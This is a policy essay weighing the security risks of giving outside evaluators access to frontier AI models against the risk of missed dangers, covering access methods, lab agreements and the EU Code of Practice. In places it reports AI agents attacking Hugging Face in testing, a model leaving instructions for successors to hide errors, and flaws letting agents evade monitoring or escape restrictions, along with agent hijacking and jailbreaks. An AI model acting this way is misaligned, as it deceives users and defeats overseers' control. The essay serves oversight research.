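Stolen weights are the clearest public danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says they would pose risks similar to those of openly published weights, but potentially without any protective measures. The thieves would not face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to be careful. A dishonest evaluator, or someone with an evaluator's login, could also endanger the public by misusing a helpful-only model. A leaked weakness in a model's safeguards is a public danger too, because anyone with ordinary access could exploit it until the developer fixed it.

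Commercial risks involve the loss of trade secrets. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a competitor could save money by learning how a developer built one. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and details of its architecture. Evaluators who work for several companies might also accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

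A company can reasonably protect its secrets, and confidentiality agreements exist for this purpose. But when it restricts access on safety grounds, it claims that the public will be safer with less outside testing. The loss of a trade secret can't support that claim, because it doesn't normally make the public less safe. If the company counts commercial losses anyway, it asks the public to accept a greater chance of a missed danger in order to protect its profits.

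One objection is that outside testing is mostly voluntary, so a developer that loses secrets may stop inviting evaluators, and the public would lose the benefit of their work. This is a good argument for protecting secrets during an evaluation. But it doesn't make a commercial loss a danger to the public, and a developer that relies on this argument should say openly that its reason is commercial.

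Information that is both commercially valuable and dangerous poses a harder problem. The techniques and know-how that improve AI systems are mainly a commercial and strategic asset, but RAND says in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that leaks could "in some cases" lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities. RAND also says that this knowledge is harder to protect than weights because it exists in documents, code and people's heads, and someone could pass it on in a short conversation.

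A developer can therefore sort information by what a leak would allow someone to do. If a training method would let a less careful group build a model that helps with biological weapons, leaking it would endanger the public, even though the method is also a trade secret. A leak that would only make a competitor's chatbot cheaper to run is a commercial problem. A developer that claims a leak would endanger the public should have to explain how the harm would happen, since almost any technical detail could contribute remotely to a dangerous model.

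### A way to weigh the two risks

Engineers face a similar question when they decide whether to inspect a structure. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021), a paper on non-destructive evaluation (inspection that does no damage), explains that an inspection has value only if it can change a decision. The decision-maker has to subtract the cost of the inspection from that value. When evaluators test an AI model, the decision-maker also has to subtract the security risk of their access.

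Restricting access therefore reduces expected harm only if:

**(added chance of a leak) × (harm of a leak) > (chance that an unrecognised danger exists) × (chance that finding it changes the decision) × (added chance of missing it) × (harm if missed)**

Here, a "leak" means any security failure that endangers the public, including misuse by an evaluator. The added chance of missing a danger is the chance that evaluators miss it with restricted access, minus the chance that they miss it with full access. If the developer provides expert support, the calculation should use the added chance that remains with that support.

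The following numbers are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose that access adds a 0.5 per cent chance of a leak, and that a leak would cause 100 units of harm. Granting access then adds 0.5% × 100 = 0.5 units of expected harm. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance of a danger the developer hasn't recognised, and that finding it would change the decision 80 per cent of the time. If restricted access makes evaluators 30 percentage points more likely to miss the danger, and missing it would also cause 100 units of harm, then restricting access adds 10% × 80% × 30% × 100 = 2.4 units of expected harm. Restricting access would cause more expected harm than it prevents, so the developer should grant access.

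With the other numbers unchanged, the added chance of a leak would have to exceed 2.4 per cent before restriction became the better choice. Restriction would also be slightly better if good expert support reduced the added chance of missing the danger from 30 points to 5, because the right side would fall to 0.4. The two sides are equal at 6.25 points, so in this example expert support has to remove nearly four-fifths of the added chance of missing the danger for restriction to break even.

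### When the developer already knows the model is dangerous

Suppose the developer already treats the model as dangerous and has restricted its release and applied its strongest safeguards. An evaluator who confirms the danger would then rarely change its decision. If the chance of an unrecognised danger multiplied by the chance of changing the decision falls from 8% to 1%, the right side becomes 1% × 30% × 100 = 0.3. The left side is still 0.5, so restriction is now better.

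Anthropic had already decided not to release Mythos widely because of its hacking skills, so another report that it was good at hacking would probably have changed little. That reasoning wouldn't apply to biology if Anthropic had tested the model's biological abilities less thoroughly. Knowing about one danger doesn't justify restricting tests for another, so a developer has to weigh the security risk of access against the chance of a missed danger separately for each kind.

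The average harm of a leak also depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. The first example assumed that any leak would cause 100 units of harm. If the model had only a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and leaking a harmless model did no damage to the public, the average harm would be 10 units. The left side would then be 0.05, and the case for access would be much stronger. Once a developer knows that its model is dangerous, the harm of a leak is again 100 units.

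A developer might say that its model is too dangerous to show to evaluators and also that it is safe enough to release without their findings. These claims conflict unless the evaluators want a helpful-only version and the public will get a well-protected one. In that case, the developer is relying heavily on its safeguards, which is a good reason for more outside testing.

The harm of a leak also varies with the kind of access. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that once anyone can download a model, it can spread worldwide and nobody can retract it. A developer that misses a danger in a closed model may still be able to withdraw it. If a leak of the weights would do 500 units of harm, the left side in the first example becomes 2.5, just enough to favour restriction. But if an evaluator misuses a model through an interface,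 the developer can close the account.

For this reason, the calculation works best when a developer applies it to one additional kind of access at a time. Suppose that a helpful-only version removes most of the chance of missing a danger, and that white-box access would reduce it by a further 3 percentage points. With the original numbers, white-box access would prevent 10% × 80% × 3% × 100 = 0.24 units of expected harm. If it created a 0.5 per cent chance of a leak, it would add 0.5 units of expected harm. The developer should then provide the helpful-only version but not white-box access.

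### Why safeguard tests keep their value

Once a developer accepts that a model is dangerous, public safety depends on the safeguards. Evaluators may have little left to learn about whether the model can help with a weapon, but they can still test whether its refusals and filters would stop someone from getting that help. The developer may not know this already, and it can respond to a bad result by fixing the weakness or delaying the release.

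Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the safeguards have a serious weakness the developer doesn't know about. If the other numbers are the same as in the first example, the right side is 50% × 80% × 30% × 100 = 12, far more than the 0.5 on the left.

The 50 per cent figure is also invented, but evaluators do often find weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its biological safeguard tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. Some were universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards on many different requests. The institute says it helped the developers fix critical vulnerabilities.

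Safeguards are getting stronger. For some kinds of malicious request, the UK AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. As weaknesses become rarer, a short test is less likely to find one, but those that remain can have serious consequences. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an alleged jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch.

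Safeguard tests can also involve less risky access. An evaluator can test the protections that customers will encounter by using the protected version of the model. The main security risk is that someone leaks a weakness the evaluator has found, and the developer can end this risk by fixing the weakness. Some tests need more, such as direct access to the filters. Charnock and colleagues warn that attackers could use leaked details of how the filters work, so the developer should weigh that access separately.

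### Estimating the numbers

Nobody has good figures for most of the quantities needed to weigh the security risk of access against a missed danger. Kembery and colleagues complain that decisions about access often rest on theoretical risks and benefits because little data exists. Hurel and colleagues found that companies disclose few incidents.

It would take many evaluations without a leak to show that the risk is low enough to justify access. In the first example, restriction becomes the better choice once the added chance of a leak exceeds 2.4 per cent. Thirty evaluations without a leak would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance per evaluation was below about 9.5 per cent. Showing that it was below 2.4 per cent would take about 124, assuming the evaluations were similar and someone would have noticed a leak.

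The added chance of missing a danger is easier to study. A developer could train a hidden ability into a test model, give several teams different kinds of access, and count how many teams found it. It could also give some of the teams expert support and see how much that reduced the difference between kinds of access. The result would be better evidence than opinion, though it might not apply to abilities that arise naturally.

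Until better figures exist, a developer can state the range it considers plausible for each quantity and check whether the result changes within those ranges. If restricting access is the better choice only when a leak is very likely and a missed danger very unlikely, the case for it is weak. Publishing the ranges would also let evaluators challenge the assumption the decision depends on.

### What the calculation leaves out

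An evaluation that doesn't change the developer's decision can still be useful to others. Charnock and colleagues argue that fuller access can strengthen trust among governments, customers and the public, because they don't have to rely on the developer's claims. The calculation gives no value to confirming that a model is safe, although a government might reasonably have refused to rely on the model without that confirmation. A superficial test that reassures people shouldn't count as a benefit, because trust is worth having only if the evaluation was good.

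Access also helps researchers prepare for later models. Kembery and colleagues suggest that if current models pose little risk and future ones pose more, now may be a critical time for safety research. An evaluator who tries a new method on today's model may find nothing alarming but learn how to test its successor. Because the calculation covers only one decision about one model, it undervalues access whenever evaluators can use what they learn on later models. A leak can also have lasting effects, especially if stolen weights or methods help others build more dangerous systems.

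Finally, the calculation does not account for who suffers the harm. A missed danger could injure people anywhere who had no say in the decision, while a leak would also harm the company that makes it. Suppose that the company bears only a tenth of any public harm but would itself lose 40 units if a leak exposed its trade secrets. With the numbers from the first example, the company's expected loss is 0.05 + (0.5% × 40) = 0.25 units if it gives access and 0.24 if it restricts it. The company would do slightly better by restricting access, even though this would raise the expected harm to the public by 1.9 units. Kembery and colleagues warn that companies may lack the incentives to manage access responsibly, and they want governments to consider regulating it.

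## Can access be made secure instead of being withheld?

A developer can lower the security risk of access by changing how evaluators reach the model, and each reduction weakens the case for withholding access. Hurel and colleagues propose controls for each of the security risks they identify. These controls are technical, procedural or contractual, and the developer, the evaluator or both are responsible for them. The controls apply established computer security principles. Under "least privilege", for example, an account can do only what its user's task requires. "Assume breach" means designing a system as though an attacker were already inside it.

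*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends layers of technical, physical and legal protection, based on how capable the possible attackers are and whether they mean harm. For example, a confidentiality agreement may keep an honest evaluator careful, but it won't stop a foreign intelligence service that has stolen the evaluator's password.

### Access through an interface

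Most evaluators of closed models already have structured access: they use the model through an interface that allows only certain operations, without access to the weights. The evaluator sends a prompt to the developer's server, which checks the account's permissions, runs the model and returns the output. The developer can widen the permissions step by step, for instance by switching off filters, returning log-probabilities or letting the evaluator fine-tune a separate copy.

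Developers can also give evaluators access to unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought.

Evaluators who control their own tests can follow up on a surprise. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes an example. OpenAI gave the US government's testers at CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI used this access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. It found two flaws that at first seemed useless because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. After further analysis, CAISI combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker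 control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. If OpenAI's staff had run a fixed list of tests for CAISI instead, the work might well have ended with two flaws that seemed useless.

An interface protects the weights because they never leave the developer's servers. It does much less to prevent misuse, because evaluators usually have to see a dangerous answer to judge it. The developer also needs to control who has an account, how long it lasts and what evaluators do with it.

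Time limits are the easiest of these controls to apply. If a login is equally likely to be stolen on any given day, an account that closes after 20 business days (28 calendar days) carries about 8 per cent of the risk of one left open by mistake for a year. Time limits inconvenience evaluators who need to return to a result, so the developer should be able to reopen an account quickly.

Logs help the developer notice misuse and trace it afterwards. They work best against unusual patterns across many queries, such as thousands of prompts designed to train an imitation of the model. They can't undo a dangerous answer once the model has given it, and a log of every prompt reveals the evaluator's secret tests to the developer. A developer could reduce this exposure by recording only the time and volume of requests and leaving the prompts with a trusted intermediary, who would open them only if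 something looked wrong.

Vetting the people who hold the accounts can make access more secure. OpenAI must approve each person the nonprofit research lab Transluce sends to work on OpenAI's premises, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is a reasonable precaution, but it also gives a developer a way to keep out critics. Tlaie and Farrell want national authorities, such as AI safety institutes, to certify or accredit evaluators. If the same authorities also vetted individuals, a developer could rely on their checks without choosing its own examiners.

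### Deeper tests without copying the model

Developers can give evaluators white-box access without handing over the weights. Tlaie and Farrell describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can indirectly run any process on the model without copying its parameters. For example, the evaluator could write a program that suppresses the activations associated with being tested, and the developer's servers would run it and return the results.

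A cap on how much data can leave the servers makes it very hard to steal the weights this way. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the evaluator can take out 1 gigabyte a day. Even an evaluator who used the whole allowance for theft would get only 1 per cent of the weights in 20 days.

The cap also restricts honest work. If each of a model's 100 layers produces 10,000 numbers for every token, at two bytes per number, the activations for one token are 2 megabytes. The daily allowance would then cover only 500 tokens, or about a page of text. The evaluator would have to do most of the analysis on the developer's servers and take away only summaries, so the developer would have to supply computing power and let the evaluator install its own tools.

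A cap does not protect short secrets, such as a description of a training method or instructions for a weapon, which might fill only a few kilobytes. White-box tests behind a cap may therefore create less danger to the public than a helpful-only model behind an ordinary interface, even though the tests sound more invasive.

Tlaie and Farrell group the technical protections for remote evaluations under five headings, which come down to five guarantees:

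- **Input privacy:** a computer can process one side's data without the other side reading it.
- **Output privacy:** nobody can work backwards from the results to the secret data.
- **Input verification:** each side can check that the other supplied what it promised, such as the right version of the model.
- **Output verification:** each side can check that the results came from the agreed computation.
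- **Flow governance:** neither side can change the rules about who receives which information without the other's consent.

When the developer's staff run evaluators' tests, the evaluators have no proof that the staff used the right model and settings. The two kinds of verification would provide that proof.

Secure enclaves, the isolated hardware that Tlaie and Farrell include among their safeguards, could provide several of these guarantees at once. The developer and evaluator first agree on an evaluation program and record its digital fingerprint. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a statement of which program it has loaded. Both sides check the signature, then the developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted tests. The program runs where neither side can watch it and releases only the agreed results.

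This approach suits a fixed set of questions much better than an exploratory test. The evaluator can't change the program without a new agreement, and if a run fails, neither side can look inside to see why. The largest models also run across many chips, all of which would need protection, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from enclaves. Enclaves remain a proposal for dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier models.

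Differential privacy, another of their suggestions, adds random noise to results so they reveal very little about any single item of data. It works well for averages, but the noise hides the detail an evaluator needs when looking for one dangerous success in a thousand attempts.

### Work on the developer's premises

Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation "the preferred but currently unfeasible format" in 2025. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was hosting evaluators on a small scale. When METR and Redwood reviewed its internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher, according to CNA. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they worked on its devices, which never left the building.

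These conditions make it much harder to copy files or use a stolen login from elsewhere. They don't stop people from remembering what they learn, so companies worry that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. The concern is practical because METR now has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Barring anyone from serving on the teams at both companies would help, as would the cooling-off periods that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists among its protocols.

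On-site access is less convenient for evaluators and makes them less independent. They have to test on machines the developer controls, which makes it harder to keep their tasks secret, and a chaperone may make employees less willing to speak freely. The developer has to provide space, equipment and supervision.

But the review found flaws that would have been hard to find from outside. AI agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another might have let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, escape its security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it had in use, though METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

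### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators work on site for months, which lets outsiders see how a company trains, tests and uses its models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give these evaluators access like an employee's.

Accenture is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, and Faculty, its specialist AI business, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic says embedded evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. Anthropic accepts that there are no settled standards for access, reporting and funding. Because Anthropic has a commercial relationship with Accenture, the arrangement is a weak test of independence, even if the access turns out to be good.

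METR's arrangement is stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six-member team has company hardware, office space, and internal tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

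UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

The principle of least privilege supports giving evaluators different amounts of access. A team that tests whether a model can help design a pathogen needs a helpful-only version and good tools, but probably not the company's training code. It is harder to justify giving the weakest publication rights to the evaluators with the least access, because they have seen the fewest secrets and Anthropic should need less control over their reports.

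### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. It said that, depending on what each evaluation needs, the teams would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (versions saved during training). Mowshowitz quotes the terms for Apollo, Goodfire and METR at length, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, describes the terms for Transluce.

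| Team | What it assesses | What it may see | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Run its own tests with tools and computing power from OpenAI; publish two reports |
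| Goodfire | Training runs, faults in models' behaviour, and alignment | The internals of models | Analyse them with its own software, mainly for OpenAI's researchers; publish some of what it learns |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, meaning training by trial and reward; also the monitoring system, under a preliminary agreement | For the training run: relevant checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records | Set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the agreed limits |
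| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only; raw reasoning; selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Use some of its own tools and tests; publish results only for released models |

Apollo is sending six people for four months, while Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. If Apollo's team works full-time, it will spend about 17 times as many working weeks at OpenAI as the two researchers did in the summer review.

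Apollo can also see code, the reasoning and rewards from reinforcement learning runs, and answers from intermediate checkpoints. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it isn't technically feasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable.

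Goodfire's work may be the first of its kind, since Goodfire specialises in interpreting models' internals and Charnock and colleagues had found no case in which external evaluators used white-box methods on a closed model. But Goodfire resembles an outside specialist helping the developer more than an evaluator checking it. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

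OpenAI says the four teams' first assessments focus on alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use. None of the teams is primarily testing whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The agreements show that a developer can give outsiders access to very sensitive systems, but they don't give biology and cybersecurity evaluators the access they need.

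### Do evaluators need an employee's access?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for employee-equivalent access, starting with the limits of testing a final checkpoint shortly before release. Some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model may arise while the company is still using it internally. For example, a misaligned model might start running without authorisation inside the company or corrupt the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And test results can be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested.

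Recent events support the argument. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so an evaluator who received only the final model would have started work too late. UA.News also reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. An evaluator would need the training records or earlier checkpoints to study how this behaviour developed.

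The argument is weaker for a dangerous-capability evaluation that measures only what a finished model can do. SecureBio needed a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol to test the model's ability to get DNA past commercial screening, but it didn't need to read the company's internal messages. If a developer offers such an evaluator a desk and a walkthrough of its training code, but only a model that refuses the test questions, the evaluator still lacks the access it needs.

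Where employee-like access is appropriate, the comparison should be with an employee who does similar work, since large companies don't let every employee see everything. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR as saying in October that evaluators would ideally have code and infrastructure access comparable to that of "an employee studying similar questions", including training code and the company's simulation tools.

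By this standard, Anthropic's description of METR's access comes close to the pledge, and OpenAI's agreements fall short. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four teams seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio. An employee investigating a strange result could normally do both. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's alignment assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

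Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and, he thinks, chose credible partners. But he concludes that they don't meet Altman's commitment. He points out that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors, and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. He hopes the pilots will lead to fuller access.

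The companies have serious reasons to limit access. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that other details, such as those about computing and training, are commercially sensitive. It presents embedded evaluators as a way to hold the company accountable without publishing everything. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad argues that the teams are getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing the company's safety claims. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

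These reasons justify starting with a pilot, and Transluce intends, by agreement with OpenAI, to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027. But they don't explain every restriction. For example, a security concern about one set of messages doesn't justify withholding all messages. Transluce has negotiated the right to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because it lets readers judge each limit individually.

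### Hands-on access and expert support together

On-site work can give evaluators the parts of hands-on access that expert support is worst at replacing. Suppose an evaluator notices that a model stops trying halfway through a hacking task. An engineer says that a recent change to the training may have taught it to give up early, an explanation the evaluator might have taken days to find with hands-on access alone. The evaluator can then test that explanation on an earlier checkpoint the same afternoon, which would not be possible with expert support alone.

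Combining access with expert support also makes attestations more useful. If an employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can look for independent evidence in the code or training records before asking OpenAI to attest to it. The evaluator can then use the developer's knowledge to decide where to look without having to take the answer on trust.

But access produces evidence only if evaluators use it to answer a clear question. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims the developer has made. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little effect on decisions.

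Some claims are difficult to verify even with excellent access. For example, Apollo will assess the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use at OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI has a million transcripts of internal use, and Apollo reads 10,000 at random without finding an attempt. Apollo could then say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.03 per cent of the transcripts contain one, but that could still mean up to about 300 transcripts. Even this assumes that Apollo's readers would recognise an attempt and that OpenAI gave them a complete set to sample from.

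Evaluators can also have more material than they can use. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, wrote afterwards that the AI analyses the team had relied on were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. More transcripts wouldn't have solved that problem. It would have helped to have more people, more time, and engineers who could point out which transcripts mattered.

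A developer that decides what evaluators may examine can leave out a danger altogether. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but in the first phase only within the largest reinforcement learning run. If a smaller run produced a more dangerous behaviour, METR would miss it, however skilled its evaluators were and however much OpenAI's staff helped. An evaluator could guard against this by choosing at least one run itself from a complete list.

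On-site work may also leave the public poorly informed about the models that matter most. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish the results. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on a warning. Governments and other companies won't learn of a danger in that model unless OpenAI or the committee tells them.

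OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay protects the public if the problem is a weakness in a model's safeguards. But there should be a deadline, or a company could delay the publication of an embarrassing finding by leaving the problem unfixed.

Even evaluators with unusually deep access may be unable to show readers why they reached their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Its October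 announcement had limited METR's redactions to categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, but METR reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment.

METR could at least disclose that redactions had occurred, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other experts might interpret it differently, but they can't see it. For them, METR's conclusion is much like an attestation, although it comes from an organisation that doesn't profit from the model's release.

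## What do existing rules say about restricting access?

Anthropic and OpenAI still decide how much access to give the evaluators they host. A rule could limit that discretion by giving evaluators a right to certain access, or by requiring a developer that withholds it to offer something in return. The most detailed rules on this are European.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. The Code of Practice gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. The European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed.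 Developers that haven't signed must still meet the Act's obligations and show in some other way that they do.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) deals with evaluators' needs in two appendices. Appendix 3.4 covers every team that evaluates a model, including the developer's own. Each team should receive:

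1. **Access** that is adequate for the evaluation. Where appropriate, this includes activations, gradients, logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities) and the chain of thought. It also includes the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model.
2. **Information**, such as the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results.
3. **Time** to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
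4. **Resources**, meaning computing power, staff and engineering support. The support includes help with finding software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

Appendix 3.5 requires developers to bring in qualified independent evaluators, with a few exceptions, and to give those evaluators all four. Evaluators must have information security protocols in place. If they need commercially confidential information, they must agree to protect it.

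Appendix 3.5 also preserves the rule on background checks from Appendix 4.4. That rule covers employees and contractors who can read or change a model's unreleased weights, or the systems that control access to them, and anyone who might reasonably gain that ability. An evaluator who sends prompts through an interface normally has no such access, so the rule gives a developer little reason to delay ordinary black-box testing. The rule matters more for embedded evaluators with an employee's permissions.

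### Two readings of the security clause

One sentence in Appendix 3.4 covers the security risks of deeper access. When judging whether heightened model access is adequate, developers must "take into account the potential risks to model security" and put appropriate security measures in place.

The sentence could mean that security risk affects how much access is adequate, so a developer could conclude that black-box access is adequate for a model if white-box access would endanger its weights. Or it could mean that adequacy depends on what the evaluation needs, and that the security risk only determines how strongly the developer must protect the access it gives.

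The word "adequacy" favours the first reading, since the sentence connects it directly with security risk. So does the glossary, which defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and mitigation includes security. A developer that withholds gradients to protect its weights can therefore claim to serve one of the Code's purposes. Under Appendix 4.3, developers should also limit access to unreleased weights, even through an interface, to people who need it.

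But the Code's Appendix 3.4 calls for access that is adequate "to conduct the model evaluations", and Appendix 3.2 requires those evaluations to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what relevant attackers could do. Appendix 3.2 lists fine-tuning as one method. If a developer's threat scenario involves criminals who fine-tune a stolen model, an evaluator who can't fine-tune the model will struggle to meet that standard.

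The security sentence also applies to the developer's own testers. If a developer lets its own staff use the helpful-only version but refuses it to outsiders who have passed the same checks, it would have to justify the difference by showing that the outsiders are more likely to leak or misuse it. The version's danger can't justify the difference, because it is equally dangerous whichever team uses it.

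The rules for testing after release are clearer. Under Measure 3.5, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought and the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures. The number of evaluators, the selection criteria and the security measures may differ for each. A developer can therefore give fewer people access to a dangerous helpful-only model and secure that access more tightly, but can't withhold the model unless the released model counts as no riskier than an earlier one already considered safe. It would be strange if the same developer could refuse evaluators that version before release, when their findings could still prevent harm. Unfinished safeguards might make an unreleased model harder to protect, which is a reason to strengthen security rather than refuse access.

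The second reading fits the text as a whole better. "Adequacy" can still have a role in it, because the developer may choose the safer of two forms of access if both would allow a proper test. For example, it could run an evaluator's white-box program on its own servers instead of handing over the weights. Neither reading makes the loss of trade secrets a reason for less access, because the sentence mentions only model security. The Code protects trade secrets through the evaluator's promise of confidentiality.

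Charnock and colleagues complain that the Code leaves appropriate access undefined. They match their three access levels to three standards in its glossary: AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. The Code's opening principles state that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler process can conclusively rule out the risk, so a developer may not always be free to choose the lowest level. AL1 excludes fine-tuning, so it probably falls short for a model close to a dangerous threshold.

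### Can support stand in for access under the Code?

Appendix 3.4 joins access, information, time and resources with "and", and Appendix 3.5 repeats all four. Neither appendix allows a developer to give less access in return for more help. Under Measure 6.2, by contrast, a developer may replace a listed security measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective. The drafters wrote no such clause for evaluators' access, which suggests that they didn't intend to allow substitutes for it.

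If adequacy depends on what the evaluation needs, support can't make up for access that is too limited for the test. If security can lower the standard, the developer may give less access, but the Code doesn't require it to give any help beyond the engineering support and information it must already provide. An evaluator denied the helpful-only version on security grounds could therefore get the same help as one that kept it. That would be worse for evaluators than a well-meaning developer's offer of extra support in exchange for reduced access.

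A developer's best argument for an exchange comes from the opening principles, which recognise developers that can "demonstrate equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means" with greater efficiency. The burden of proof is on the developer. It could try to show that its staff, running an evaluator's fixed set of tasks 500 times on a helpful-only model, produce results as good as the evaluator would get. This would be much harder to show for exploratory work, and Measure 3.2 requires evaluations to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

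The Code further limits the exchange by requiring developers to get an evaluator's express permission before storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of its tests. A developer's staff who run those tests or check the results for bugs would almost inevitably do both, so the developer can offer this kind of support but can't impose it. The developer needs the same permission to log prompts so that it can detect misuse. The Code doesn't settle whether the developer may refuse access to an evaluator who withholds permission.

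Help from the developer's own staff can't count as the external evaluation. The glossary defines an independent external evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from its control when reaching conclusions.

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, can check what access evaluators received. Before release, a developer normally has to send the office a report describing the access and resources it gave its own teams and outsiders. The developer may instead have the outside evaluators tell the office directly what access they had. If the developer's staff had a helpful-only version and the outsiders had only a model that refused, the office could see this difference. The public might not see it, because developers only have to publish a summary.

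### If a developer finds no qualified evaluator

The Code allows a developer to do without outside evaluators in two cases: when its model is no riskier than an earlier model that already counts as safe, and when the developer searches for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, the developer must take the additional uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

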